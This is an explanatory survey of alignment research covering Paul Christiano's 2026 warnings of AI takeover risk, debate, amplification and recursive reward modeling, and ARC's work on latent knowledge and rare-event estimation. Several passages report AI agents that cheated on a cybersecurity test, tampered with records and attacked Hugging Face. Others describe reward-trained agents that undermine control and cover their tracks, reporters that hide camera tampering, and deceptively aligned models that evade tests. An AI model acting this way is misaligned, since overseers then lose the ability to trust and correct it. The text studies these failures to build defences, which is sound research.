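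Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, who had helped to invent PPO, went to Anthropic less than three months after Leike but gave a different reason for leaving. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2025), he said that he was not leaving for lack of support for alignment research, that OpenAI's leaders had been very committed to investing in it, and that the decision was a personal one about how to spend the next phase of his career. A departing founder has every reason to be polite, so the statement may not include everything he thought. But his next move does not suggest a hidden objection to RLHF either. After about six months at Anthropic, he joined Thinking Machines Lab, the start-up that Murati had founded after leaving OpenAI.

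Irving, Christiano and Leike all came to spend much of their time on methods meant to succeed or supplement RLHF. They had planned this work while they were still building RLHF, and Leike did a good deal of his at OpenAI. People seem to have left the company over disagreements about who ran it and what it prioritized. Christiano comes closest to having left over research direction, but he describes his choice as one between theory and experiments.

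### Christiano's return to OpenAI

In April 2024 Christiano joined the leadership of the US AI Safety Institute, a government body set up to test advanced models (SiliconANGLE, 2024). He stayed on when the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. On 9 September 2026, OpenAI announced that he was returning as a director.

Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that Christiano was joining the boards of both OpenAI and its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation's notice specifies that he is a full member of its own board and a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI Group, the company it controls. This fits a commitment in OpenAI's *Our structure* that, within a year of the company's reorganisation in October 2025, a second Foundation director would sit only on the nonprofit's board.

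Christiano also joined the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across OpenAI. Under an agreement between OpenAI and California's attorney general, the committee can halt the release of a model. He remains a senior technical adviser to the government, but the OpenAI Foundation says he will recuse himself there from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations, which had been a large part of his government work.

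His own explanation was far gloomier than a new director's usually is. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote that there was a meaningful risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI "in the very near term", and that the industry, OpenAI included, was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. His argument has two parts:

- **AI systems may soon do AI research by themselves.** Each improvement would then produce more and better automated researchers. Christiano thinks this loop might be strong enough to overcome shortages of computing power and diminishing returns. Six months of it could bring more progress in algorithms than the field has made since the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, appeared nearly a decade ago. He thinks full automation could take anywhere from several months to several years.
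- **Developers train AI agents by reinforcement learning to get as much reward as they can.** He says this could lead agents to undermine human control, seek power and resources, and cover their tracks, all in pursuit of goals that merely went along with reward during training. Recent incidents suggest to him that the danger is more than theoretical.

If both parts are right, the technical problem gets harder just as mistakes become more harmful. Christiano expects that people would permanently lose control of a superintelligent system built without more robust alignment, and that most people could die as a result. He put the risk at 4% over the following year and 15% over three years, and described these figures as subjective beliefs, not the output of a model.

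In the second part, Christiano was writing about reinforcement learning in general, not rejecting RLHF in particular, and his statement does not mention human feedback. An agent's reward can come from a program that checks whether a task succeeded, and many of the objections to judges' mistakes would then apply to the program instead. His view of the evidence has changed since 2023, when he treated deceptive alignment as an open question. By 2026 he thought that public incidents had begun to bear out the broader worry about agents trained on reward.

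He named no incident in the statement, but two months later he described one in the Hinton Lectures, a Toronto series named after the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), he told the audience about agents that cheated on a cybersecurity test, tampered with records and attacked Hugging Face. This sounds like the ExploitGym episode, which supports only part of his claim, because trying to find out how a scorer works does not amount to seeking power for its own sake.

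His estimates of the risk of an AI takeover had also risen. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) records that he opened the first lecture, on 9 November, by saying that he saw a high risk of a takeover within three years. He put the risk over the next year at about 10%, up from 4% in September, and wanted AI labs to stop their work on algorithms immediately (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). Infobae suggests why he had become more worried. In two months he had raised his estimate of the chance that AI progress would keep accelerating from 50% to about two-thirds, though he had little confidence in the data. He also said that AI had advanced more in mathematics during October than in the previous decade.

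Press reports sometimes gave Christiano's risk estimates without their conditions. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved” in One Year*, begins by suggesting that a coin toss may be the best odds available over the next year or so. In the passage Wilkins then quotes, Christiano applied those odds to a world that builds AI as quickly and easily as it can. Infobae reports that he expects the real risk to be much lower because the industry will not move that fast.

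Wilkins also criticises the appointment, arguing that a man who believes all this should not help govern a company that builds the technology. Some safety researchers worried instead that joining the board would make Christiano less willing to criticise OpenAI in public, and one gave up his membership of a shared research centre in protest. Others replied that it was useful to have people both inside and outside powerful institutions.

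Wilkins's criticism is convincing only if Christiano could reduce the risk more by staying away, and Christiano says he joined because he believes the opposite. The worry about his candour is harder to answer, since he himself argued in 2023 that AI companies needed pressure from outsiders. His lectures show that a director can still say alarming things about the industry, but they do not show whether he would speak out against OpenAI in particular. He said in his statement that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's safety practices, and that people should judge OpenAI by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

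## The case for stronger judges: amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling

Between May and November 2018, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published three proposals for training AI on work that people cannot judge unaided: debate, amplification and recursive reward modeling. Each paper shared at least two authors with the 2017 RLHF paper. All three proposals keep human judgement as the source of the training signal and use AI to improve that judgement.

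The argument for these methods is that RLHF improves models without improving their judges. If each model also helps people judge the next one, the judges improve too. In the earlier example of 100 answers, a helper that pointed out four in five of the flaws a judge would otherwise miss would cut the miss rate from 50% to 10%, and the flawed share of accepted answers from 82% to 47%. That share is still too high, but a better helper would lower it further, and AI companies are already trying to build better helpers.

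Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) also argue, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, that a technique that stops working on more capable systems is only a stopgap, and that developers will be tempted to skip a safe method if it makes their models worse or more expensive. Helping the judge need not limit what the model can do.

The case depends on checking work being easier than doing it. Leike and colleagues state this as an assumption and acknowledge that it can fail, since judging a bare "yes" can be as hard as answering the question. They argue that asking the model for an explanation usually restores the checker's advantage, because an explanation is easier to check than to produce.

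### Recursive reward modeling

The scheme of Leike and colleagues makes the smallest change to RLHF. It runs as a loop:

1. People train a first assistant with ordinary RLHF, on a task narrow enough for them to judge.
2. They use that assistant to help them judge a second model, which is learning a harder task.
3. The second model helps them judge a third, and so on.

One of the paper's examples is a model that writes fantasy novels. To compare two drafts, a judge would have to read both in full. Developers therefore first train assistants to summarise the plot, describe how the characters develop, check the grammar and assess the prose. Most educated people could do these jobs, so they can judge the assistants directly. With the assistants' reports, the judges can compare whole novels much faster, and developers use their choices to train a reward model in the usual way.

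Within each round, everything except the help is ordinary RLHF, so this scheme is clearly an extension of the method.

The assistants have to check everything that matters. If none of them checks whether the plot is copied from another book, the judges will not penalise copying, and training may push the model writing the novel towards it. Leike and colleagues suggest that one model could propose what to check while another looks for omissions.

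Errors could also build up from round to round, since an assistant that overlooks flaws helps train a worse successor. Leike and colleagues compare the guarantee they would like to a proof by induction: if the first assistant is sound, and every sound assistant produces a sound successor, the whole chain is sound. They leave open whether anyone could keep the errors small enough for the second condition to hold. People also do a smaller share of the work each round, so they rely more and more on assistants they cannot fully check. Leike and colleagues caution readers not to treat the paper as a plan that would achieve alignment if someone carried it out.

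### Amplification

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) give the assistants to a person answering a question, whereas Leike and colleagues give them to a judge. The person splits the question into easier ones, gives each to a copy of an AI system, and combines the answers. The system then learns to produce the combined answer in one step. This makes the copies more useful, so the person can answer a slightly harder question, and the cycle repeats.

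The paper gives the example of a city choosing between two public transport designs. Nobody wants to wait ten years to see which design works, and a snap judgement could easily be wrong. Suppose a planner splits the choice into four questions: which design serves passengers better, which costs less, which disrupts the city less, and which is more likely to go wrong? Each question splits into four more, and each of those into another four. For instance, service to passengers depends partly on capacity, which depends partly on how many trains an hour a junction can take. The three levels contain 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 sub-questions, each small enough for a person to check, given the answers to the questions below it.

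Training works from the bottom up. At first the system's answers are random, so the planner answers questions like the one about the junction without help, and the system learns to copy those answers. The planner then turns to the 16 questions on the level above, answering each by combining four of the system's answers. Once the system can answer those 16 directly, the planner moves on to the four main questions, and finally to the choice between the designs. The planner never has to consider more than one question and four answers at a time. The finished system chooses a design immediately, and may use a quite different method from the planner's.

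Mistakes on subquestions can make the final answer wrong. Answering the original question and all its subquestions takes 85 judgements. If each judgement is right 99% of the time, mistakes are independent, and any one makes the final answer wrong, that answer will be right only 43% of the time. If each is right 99.9% of the time, this rises to 92%. With real questions, mistakes often matter less, because a slightly wrong maintenance cost may not change which design is better.

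Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five algorithmic puzzles. In one, the system saw a way of shuffling 64 items and had to work out where an item would be after up to 63 repetitions. This puzzle splits into smaller ones, since 40 shuffles are the same as 20 followed by another 20. The system learned all five puzzles almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers, though it used about twice the computation per question. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, whereas training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples.

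In these experiments, a short program, rather than a person, split up the questions. As the paper acknowledges, the results are therefore good evidence that the training process is stable, but they give no evidence that people can split up questions about transport.

Unlike RLHF, the 2018 version of amplification uses no reward model or reinforcement learning, because the system simply learns to predict the answers of a person who has help. Christiano and colleagues expected that many important applications would instead learn a reward function from the assisted person and train the system to maximise it. That would be RLHF with an assisted person as the judge. Leike and colleagues describe recursive reward modeling as this kind of amplification, so it differs from the 2018 version mainly in training the system to maximise a learned reward rather than imitate the assisted person.

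### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes helping a human judge through a zero-sum contest between two copies of a model. Both copies see the same question and state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and the judge decides which copy gave the most true and useful information. Neither copy has to defend a falsehood, and both may give the same answer.

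The central claim is that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". On the transport question, suppose one debater, Alice, prefers the first design and the other, Bob, prefers the second. Alice makes four claims, one for each of the planner's main questions. Bob attacks the claim about passengers. Alice supports it with four more specific claims, Bob attacks the one about capacity, and Alice supports that with another four. Bob then denies that the junction can take 24 trains an hour. The judge looks up the signalling specification and decides the debate on that point.

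The judge has read 12 claims and checked one. If it is true, the judge also has some reason to believe the other 11, because Bob needed only one false claim to win and had an incentive to attack the weakest. A short debate can therefore substitute for checking a very large argument in full. This reasoning depends on each side opening with its best case, so a debater who switches to a new line of argument loses. The rule would be odd in an ordinary discussion, where people should change their minds.

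Debate also relies less on human imagination than amplification does. The planner in amplification has to think of the right sub-questions, at least early in training, while the opponent in a debate looks for the most damaging one, which may be something no planner would have asked. Irving and colleagues note that amplification could gain the same advantage if developers trained its questioner as an adversary.

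Debate retains much of RLHF. A person's verdict supplies the reward, and Irving and colleagues planned to let a reward model judge most of the debates. They added an opponent and asked people to compare arguments instead of answers. The debate is needed only during training, and afterwards the model can answer without debating.

Irving and colleagues acknowledge in a section heading that training a model to be as convincing as possible sounds dangerous. They argue against rewarding both debaters for honesty instead, because nobody has a definition of honesty to reward and the two could then agree on the same lie. They add that ordinary reinforcement learning can already teach a system to fool whatever gives it rewards. This is a fair point in favour of debate over plain RLHF, which has no opponent to object. But the advantage depends on the opponent noticing the lie, and Irving and colleagues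 worry that once both debaters become honest, they could forget how to expose lies, which would make lying a winning strategy again.

### Why a weak judge might be enough

Irving and colleagues supported their proposal with a result from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve problems. They replaced the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.

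Alone, this judge can answer the questions in a class called P. If a model supplies an answer with evidence and the judge only has to check it, the pair can handle the class NP, which most computer scientists believe is larger. Irving and colleagues put training on human preferences at this level. An opponent takes the judge further, because an answer now has to survive every possible reply, and each extra round adds another layer:

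$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots)$$

In words, Alice has an opening statement $x_0$ such that she can answer whatever Bob replies, and so on until the judge $H$ accepts her side of the question $q$. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play solves every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

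A judge can quickly settle a debate over how many primes there are below $2^{1000}$, even though no computer could check every number in that range. Alice gives a total and a count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, either at least one of those counts is wrong or the two do not add up to the total. Bob points to a half with a wrong count, Alice splits that half in two, and after 1,000 rounds they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to check Alice's addition and test whether that number is prime, which takes very little time.

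Bob can play this way only if he knows which half is wrong. The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, which guarantees that he knows. It also allows mathematicians to pick a suitable judge for each problem, and assumes that this judge never applies its rule incorrectly. Human judges are less reliable. For instance, they tend to accept arguments for things they already believe. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and say that only experiments can show whether people judge well enough. Still, the theorem establishes that a judge's limited ability does not by itself severely limit what the judge can supervise.

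### Whether work splits up, and whether safety survives it

Amplification requires that a person coordinating several copies of a model can do better than one copy alone. The gain each time can be small, and Christiano and colleagues say that ten copies that together do only 10% better than one would still be worth learning from. They also note that human organisations often outperform individuals, even though they suffer from office politics and conflicting incentives that copies of a model should not have. They left a convincing demonstration on real tasks to future work.

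Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the risks of advanced AI, doubted that difficult thinking would split up like this, or that the result would be safe if it did. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, published with Christiano's replies, he imagined a bureaucracy of helpers who each work for one day and are clever enough to learn algebra in that time. He asked how they could invent Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that takes more calculus than any of them could learn in a day.

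They might manage it by following instructions blindly, as clerks could carry out a computer program on paper. Their good intentions would then not affect the outcome, because no clerk would know what the program was doing. Yudkowsky borrows the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese follows written rules that produce fluent Chinese replies. The man could not use the room to order a meal he likes, and kind, careful clerks likewise could not steer a program they did not understand.

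Christiano agreed that safe parts do not guarantee a safe whole, but argued that misalignment arises specifically from harmful optimisation pressures within a system. He argued that developers could begin with weak agents free of these pressures, and combine the agents in ways that make them more capable without introducing such pressures. He thought the remaining dispute was about how far thinking can be split up, and proposed to settle it by finding simple tasks on which the two of them would predict different results.

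In his reply, Christiano explained what has to go right, but not how developers could recognise a combination that has gone wrong. He was counting on other research for that, and never meant amplification to be sufficient on its own. Yudkowsky described a program that solves a Rubik's Cube as requested but also secretly sends mobile-phone signals. Testing the program easily confirms that it solves the cube, but can easily miss the signals. Christiano hoped that a more capable overseer with access to a weaker agent's thinking could detect such side effects, and that separate methods would find the situations in which an agent was likely to behave badly. He called both problems hard.

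### Obfuscated arguments

The most damaging objection to debate came from people who were trying to make it work. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on experiments in which people debated physics problems before less expert judges. They had closed several loopholes in the rules. For example, to stop debaters from changing what they meant halfway through, they let the opponent question someone who had seen only the earlier part of the debate. But they had no remedy for a tactic they named the obfuscated argument.

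In logical terms, the tactic works as follows. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false conclusion, F. She picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and claims both that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these claims is false. It is the first if A is false, and the second if A is true, since a true statement cannot imply a false one. Unless Bob can find out whether A is true, he does not know which claim to attack. Alice can split each claim again in the same way. After six rounds she has 64 claims, as many as at the lowest level of the transport question, and only one is false. Neither debater knows which one it is, and a judge who checks one at random has a 1.6% chance of finding it.

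An honest argument can look almost identical to a dishonest one. The honest argument may also be long, and a single error may be enough to invalidate it, so a dishonest opponent can always claim that it must contain a mistake somewhere. The judge will find every step it checks in the honest argument correct, but nearly every step in the dishonest argument is correct too. Irving and others had foreseen years earlier that limited debaters might run into problems like this. Barnes and Christiano observed that people could construct dishonest arguments of this kind for every physics question they had been studying.

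The honest debater's obvious response is to say that the argument looks suspicious and debate that instead. A physicist may have good grounds for the suspicion, but they are often an intuition, built up over many problems, that one approach will get messy, and a layperson cannot check that step by step.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that the PSPACE result had made them too optimistic. They argued that if the debaters have only polynomial time, the judge can trust conclusions only in a much smaller class, MA, which roughly covers conclusions with a complete proof short enough to write down and check. Debate is hardly necessary for such proofs, because the debaters could write out their arguments in full and a model could look for errors. Amplification has the same weakness whenever someone splits a question into parts that the model cannot answer, since it may be impossible to tell a bad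 split from a good one without expanding the whole tree of subquestions.

### Debate between limited debaters

Later theorists therefore tried to prove results about debaters with realistic amounts of computing power. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras made the first attempt in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). In their protocol, the debater who is right needs little more computation than it would take to solve the problem, and the number of human judgements does not grow with the size of the problem. For example, a person might read the same small number of sentences whether a contract was short or very long. Brown-Cohen and his colleagues proved this first for judges who always answer a question the same way, and then for judges whose answers vary at random.

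The drawback is that the debaters have to write out the entire argument in steps a person could judge. For a large computer program, that would mean documentation thorough enough to answer every plausible criticism in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why this may be impossible. A model's own computation can be short even when a version that people could follow is too long for the model to produce. Splitting the argument up and exploring only one branch would avoid that problem, but it also makes obfuscation possible again.

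*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) still has Alice, the prover, break her claim into smaller ones, but it gives Bob, the estimator, an easier job. He only has to give each smaller claim a probability of being true, rather than find the false one. Alice then has to choose a probability she thinks is wrong, say whether it is too high or too low, and continue the debate there. If she has built an argument with a flaw that even she cannot locate, she cannot tell which of Bob's probabilities to challenge, and on average she loses.

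In the example with 64 claims, Bob can give each one a 63/64 probability of being true, or about 98.4%. None of these estimates looks unreasonable, but together they imply one false claim on average, which is enough to defeat an argument that needs all 64 to be true.

The same move can also defeat an honest argument. If Alice's 64 claims are all true and her conclusion needs every one of them, Bob can still lower each probability slightly, and no single error is large enough for her to gain much by correcting it. The protocol therefore guarantees her a win only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the claims cannot greatly change the probability of the conclusion. An argument whose conclusion needs only 32 of the 64 claims would be stable. It fails only if 33 or more claims are false, and if one is false on average, the chance of that is at most 1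 in 33, or about 3%.

The paper proves two things about questions where both a "yes" and a "no" have proofs that can be verified with the help of human judgement:

- An honest prover with a stable argument, made of parts she can solve, can always win.
- An honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, stable argument or not, with a similar amount of computation.

The second guarantee matters more for safety, and it does not depend on stability. When every available argument is unstable, the protocol rejects true conclusions along with false ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend this caution by arguing that human judgements are imprecise, so people should distrust any argument that depends on getting many of them exactly right. That seems reasonable for transport policy. Unless the prover can find a more robust argument, it is harder to accept for mathematics and software,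 where a sound argument often depends on every one of its many steps. For software, they suggest supplying many overlapping tests.

The guarantees also leave much of the training process uncovered. The proof constructs Bob's strategy by playing Alice repeatedly against herself, which works only once her strategy is fixed, but in practice both models would be changing at the same time. Success also means answering almost all questions from a given distribution correctly, so a model could meet that standard and still, on rare occasions, fail on a very important question. Irving and colleagues warned in 2018 that debate was not designed to make models robust in unfamiliar situations, so developers who used it would still need another way to address failures of generalisation.

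An earlier preprint defined stability in a way that made the theorem wrong, and three of the co-authors found and corrected the error. The July 2026 version, which lists Irving at a new organisation called Resolution, measures changes in each claim's overall probability instead of its probability given other claims. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) has since equated this stability condition with fractional block sensitivity, an existing measure of how easily a function's output flips when groups of its inputs change, so theorists can now use established tools to study which arguments meet the condition.

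Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) showed in *Debate is efficient with your time* that a judge can decide a debate correctly by inspecting a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, even for problems as hard as those in PSPACE. About 23 bits are enough for any function that a circuit of a million logic gates can compute. These results cover how much the judge must read, not how much the debaters must compute, so they strengthen the original case for weak judges but do not solve the problem of obfuscation.

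All of these protocols also need an argument that people can follow, at least one step at a time. Barnes and Christiano observed that experts are justifiably confident about many things because of long experience, even though they could not write out such an argument in a reasonable time. A model trained on an enormous amount of data may have learned many things that are similarly hard to argue for. Barnes and Christiano thought debate would help little in these cases, and that developers would need some other reason to trust what the model had learned.

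## The case for finding out what the model knows: latent knowledge and ARC's theory

Debate and amplification help people judge what someone can find and explain, but a model may also represent facts it never reports. Alignment researchers call these facts latent knowledge.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for Christiano's nonprofit, ARC. They assume for the sake of argument that debate, amplification and recursive reward modeling all work as intended. They argue that even then, a model could know that a plan is disastrous while every judge, however well assisted, approves it.

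### The diamond and the camera

ARC's example is a vault that protects a diamond. An AI system runs the vault's devices in combinations too complicated for the owner to follow. One part of the system, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a possible plan, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate predicted videos, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the system searches for plans whose predicted videos score well. This is close to RLHF, except that people judge a forecast instead of an output.

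Suppose under one plan a thief takes the diamond and leaves a picture of it in front of the camera. The predicted video looks perfect, so people approve the plan. Yet the predictor could hardly have forecast that video without representing the picture somewhere in its calculations. More cameras would help for a while, but a more capable system might find plans that get past them all, and the owner would have to keep adding safeguards. Christiano and colleagues would rather ask the system whether the diamond is still there.

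ARC proposes adding a second output, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions in ordinary language. People train it on cases they fully understand, including tampering that anyone could spot, and hope it will answer harder questions honestly too.

Two different kinds of reporter would do well in this training. A "direct translator" puts the predictor's internal information about the diamond into words. A "human simulator" predicts what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer. If people label 10,000 training questions correctly, both reporters match every label, and nothing in the data favours the translator. If people get 50 labels wrong, the simulator still matches all 10,000 but the translator matches only 9,950, so training favours the simulator. When a later plan hides a theft from the camera, the simulator will answer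 that the diamond is safe.

### Two attempts to rule out the human simulator

An obvious remedy is to give people more help with labelling. AI assistants trained by debate or amplification could help them investigate the vault, learn new science and recognise subtler tampering. A reporter that simulated an unaided person would then get some labels wrong.

The counterexample is a reporter that simulates a person who has the assistants' help. It fits all the new labels, but it fails when the predictor relies on something that neither the person nor the assistants have discovered, such as an obscure fact about how transistors fail. The predictor is trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its errors. This may find some patterns with far less computation than scientific investigation would need. Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of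 AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that could also explain why a protein folds as it does. The second might take much more computation to train. Developers could keep using more computation to build better assistants, but Christiano and colleagues look for a solution that adds only a little to the computation needed to train the system.

The other remedy keeps the same labels and penalises reporters according to how they compute their answers. The predictor computes events before it computes the video. A direct translator can answer once the predictor has computed that a thief takes the diamond, while a human simulator also needs the predictor's computation of what the camera will show. Developers could therefore penalise reporters that draw on late stages of the predictor's computation.

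Here the counterexample is a careful thief who tampers with the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is compromised, it is clear that people will believe the diamond is safe, even though the theft may or may not happen. A reporter could answer "safe" as soon as it established either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so. It would incur a smaller penalty than the translator because it would finish sooner, but it would miss the theft.

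Other penalties had similar problems. A complexity penalty, for example, favours the translator only while a dictionary from the predictor's concepts to human ones is simpler than a model of a person. That dictionary may grow as the predictor does. Christiano and colleagues did not think these failures proved the problem insoluble. Christiano put the chance that a solution exists for every case at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%.

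### Designing for the worst case

The report presents this method as a game. A "builder" proposes a way to train the reporter, and a "breaker" describes a possible, but not necessarily likely, situation in which that training would produce a bad reporter. In the vault example, the breaker can suppose that both the predictor and the person reason with a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables linked by probabilities. Christiano and colleagues expect real models to be much messier, but they doubt that the messiness would make an honest reporter easier to train.

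They set this standard because they fear that a method that works on human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, before anyone has time to replace it. Working on paper also lets them reject many ideas in the time it would take to test one. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges on its website that this approach may completely miss strategies that exploit important structure in realistic models.

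Optimists see two ways the worst case might never matter. Reporters trained on easy questions may turn out to be honest, in which case the mismatch between a model's concepts and human ones "will never really come up". Or developers may need only moderately capable models, which they can supervise with debate and similar methods, and those models could then help solve the rest of the problem. The second hope is close to Christiano's 2023 defence of RLHF.

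A counterexample on paper cannot refute either hope, because it shows only that a method isn't guaranteed to work, not that it will fail on the networks people actually train. Only experiments, such as those with probes that read a network's internal activity, can show how often real models resemble the human simulator. The report argues that theory is useful either way, because experimenters can use it to decide which failures to look for.

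In *Returning to ARC* (2026), which announced his return as the centre's executive director, Christiano later guessed that there was a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control would break down before AI became broadly superhuman. On that estimate, the optimists are probably right that the methods will hold, although he thinks developers could still apply them badly. The risk of failure is still high enough to justify worst-case research as a precaution.

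### Heuristic arguments

A reporter might be easier to trust if developers knew why the predictor behaved as it did. The Alignment Research Center has described its research as an attempt to combine interpretability with formal verification, the practice of proving that a program meets a specification. It does not expect anyone to find such proofs for large neural networks, so it looks for a weaker kind of argument.

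*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts from a habit of working mathematicians. When they know the probability of each of two events but nothing about how the events are related, they provisionally multiply the probabilities to estimate the chance that both happen. Applied to primes, this reasoning suggests that there are infinitely many pairs that differ by two, which nobody has proved. It also wrongly suggests infinitely many pairs that differ by one, until someone points out that one number in each pair must be even. A heuristic argument of this kind gives a best guess that later arguments can overturn.

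One of the paper's examples is a small circuit with three inputs, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The last gate outputs 1 when exactly one of two intermediate values is 1. Treating every gate's inputs as independent gives each of those values a 3/8 chance of being 1, so the estimated chance that the circuit outputs 1 is

$$\frac{3}{8}\cdot\frac{5}{8} + \frac{5}{8}\cdot\frac{3}{8} = \frac{30}{64} \approx 0.47.$$

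The true figure is 0.25, because only two of the eight possible inputs produce a 1. The two intermediate values share an input and agree more often than independent values would. An argument that accounts for the shared input should lower the estimate.

Christiano and colleagues want a program, called a heuristic estimator, that takes a quantity and a set of arguments and returns a best guess. They list six properties it should have. For example, its estimate of a sum should equal the sum of its estimates for each term, it should accept whatever people can prove, and irrelevant arguments should not change its estimate. They knew of no estimator with all six. ARC's *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) later explored a further requirement, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

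A valid argument can sometimes make even an ideal estimator's guess worse. Suppose three unknown numbers are each equally likely to be 1 or −1, so the best guess for their sum is 0. A proof that the first is 1 raises the guess to 1. If the other two are both −1, the true sum is −1, and the error has grown from 1 to 2. Someone who chose arguments to mislead the estimator could usually do so.

### Unusual reasons and rare outputs

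ARC hoped to use such explanations to detect when a model produces a normal-looking output for an abnormal reason. It calls this mechanistic anomaly detection. In ordinary footage, the vault's camera shows a diamond because a diamond is in front of it. An explanation of the predictor's behaviour in those cases would not account for a video that shows a diamond because a picture covers the lens. A monitor could flag that video even if nobody had thought of the trick.

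This idea remains a hope. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's personal account from 2026, reports that nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, let alone produced serious evidence for it. The researcher could not say how it would work and doubted that any colleague could. ARC had mostly put the idea aside while working on explaining why models perform well at all.

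The centre has made more progress on estimating how often a model produces a rare, disastrous output. These estimates are relevant to the failure of generalisation because training may never include an event that happens once in a billion runs.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simple illustration. Suppose an output counts as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If an analysis of the network shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is $10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{-18}$. Estimating the three probabilities takes about three million runs of the model, whereas observing a catastrophe would take about $10^{18}$ runs. Developers could then train the model to reduce the estimate without having seen a catastrophe.

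They would also need a detector that recognised a catastrophic output, and a model smarter than the detector might fool it. So better estimates of rare events do not solve the original problem of judgement.

### Competing with random sampling

In 2025 ARC reorganised its research around a benchmark called the matching sampling principle. The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on $N$ random inputs and take the mean. The expected squared error is $\sigma^2/N$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the outputs, so cutting the typical error to a tenth takes 100 times as many runs. The principle conjectures that, given a suitable explanation of the network, some "mechanistic" method can always do at least as well in about the same time.

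ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its main rule is that a mechanistic method never assumes unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. Suppose a network has 1,024 possible inputs and a crude argument suggests that its average output is 0. Someone then checks 100 of the inputs, and the network outputs 1 on each. Sampling gives an estimated average of 1. A mechanistic method counts those 100 outputs and keeps its default guess of 0 for the other 924, which gives 100/1,024, or about 0.1.

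That would usually be a bad estimate. ARC claims that if the network really outputs 1 on every input, there is a short explanation of why, and that a mechanistic method should change its answer only when given that explanation. This rule makes more sense for deceptive alignment, because a model that behaves well whenever anyone tests it would defeat any method that extrapolates from tests.

*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* describes the hope that a network with a trillion parameters would have an explanation with about a trillion parameters. An algorithm would read the explanation, so nobody would need to understand it. Most interpretability researchers want an explanation that people can follow, even if it covers only part of the network.

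Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, proved a result for very simple networks. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a network in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. The weights were random, as they are before training starts. Their algorithm estimates a network's average output without running the network. It starts with the average and spread of the inputs and uses the weights to calculate how these statistics, and more complicated correlations, change from layer to layer.

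For networks of width $n$, sampling takes time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ to reach a typical error of $\varepsilon$, while the new algorithm takes time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$. The proof covers networks with a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions (the nonlinear step at each unit), and applies only to sufficiently small errors. It guarantees an advantage only when the network is wide enough.

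Wu and colleagues then tested the algorithm on networks 256 units wide, with a more common activation function. With equal computation, its best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the most elaborate versions began to do worse than sampling. These comparisons measure computation in arithmetic operations. The algorithm often takes longer to run than sampling because, as ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) reports, no serious effort was made to optimise it for real hardware.

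The results for rare events matter more for safety. With about as much computation as 5,695 random runs, the algorithm estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. That many random runs would have about a 1% chance of producing such an event even once.

### What is missing for trained networks

There is much less evidence on trained networks. Jacob Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* covers earlier ARC work in which methods that use a model's internals estimated the probability of rare outputs better than naive sampling did. The team then moved to simpler models. By the end of 2025 ARC had made progress on two-layer networks with only one trained layer, but had not solved that case. Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. This worked, but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They credit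 Fischer and colleagues with using a simpler version of the approach in 2022 to train small models on tasks such as recognising handwritten digits.

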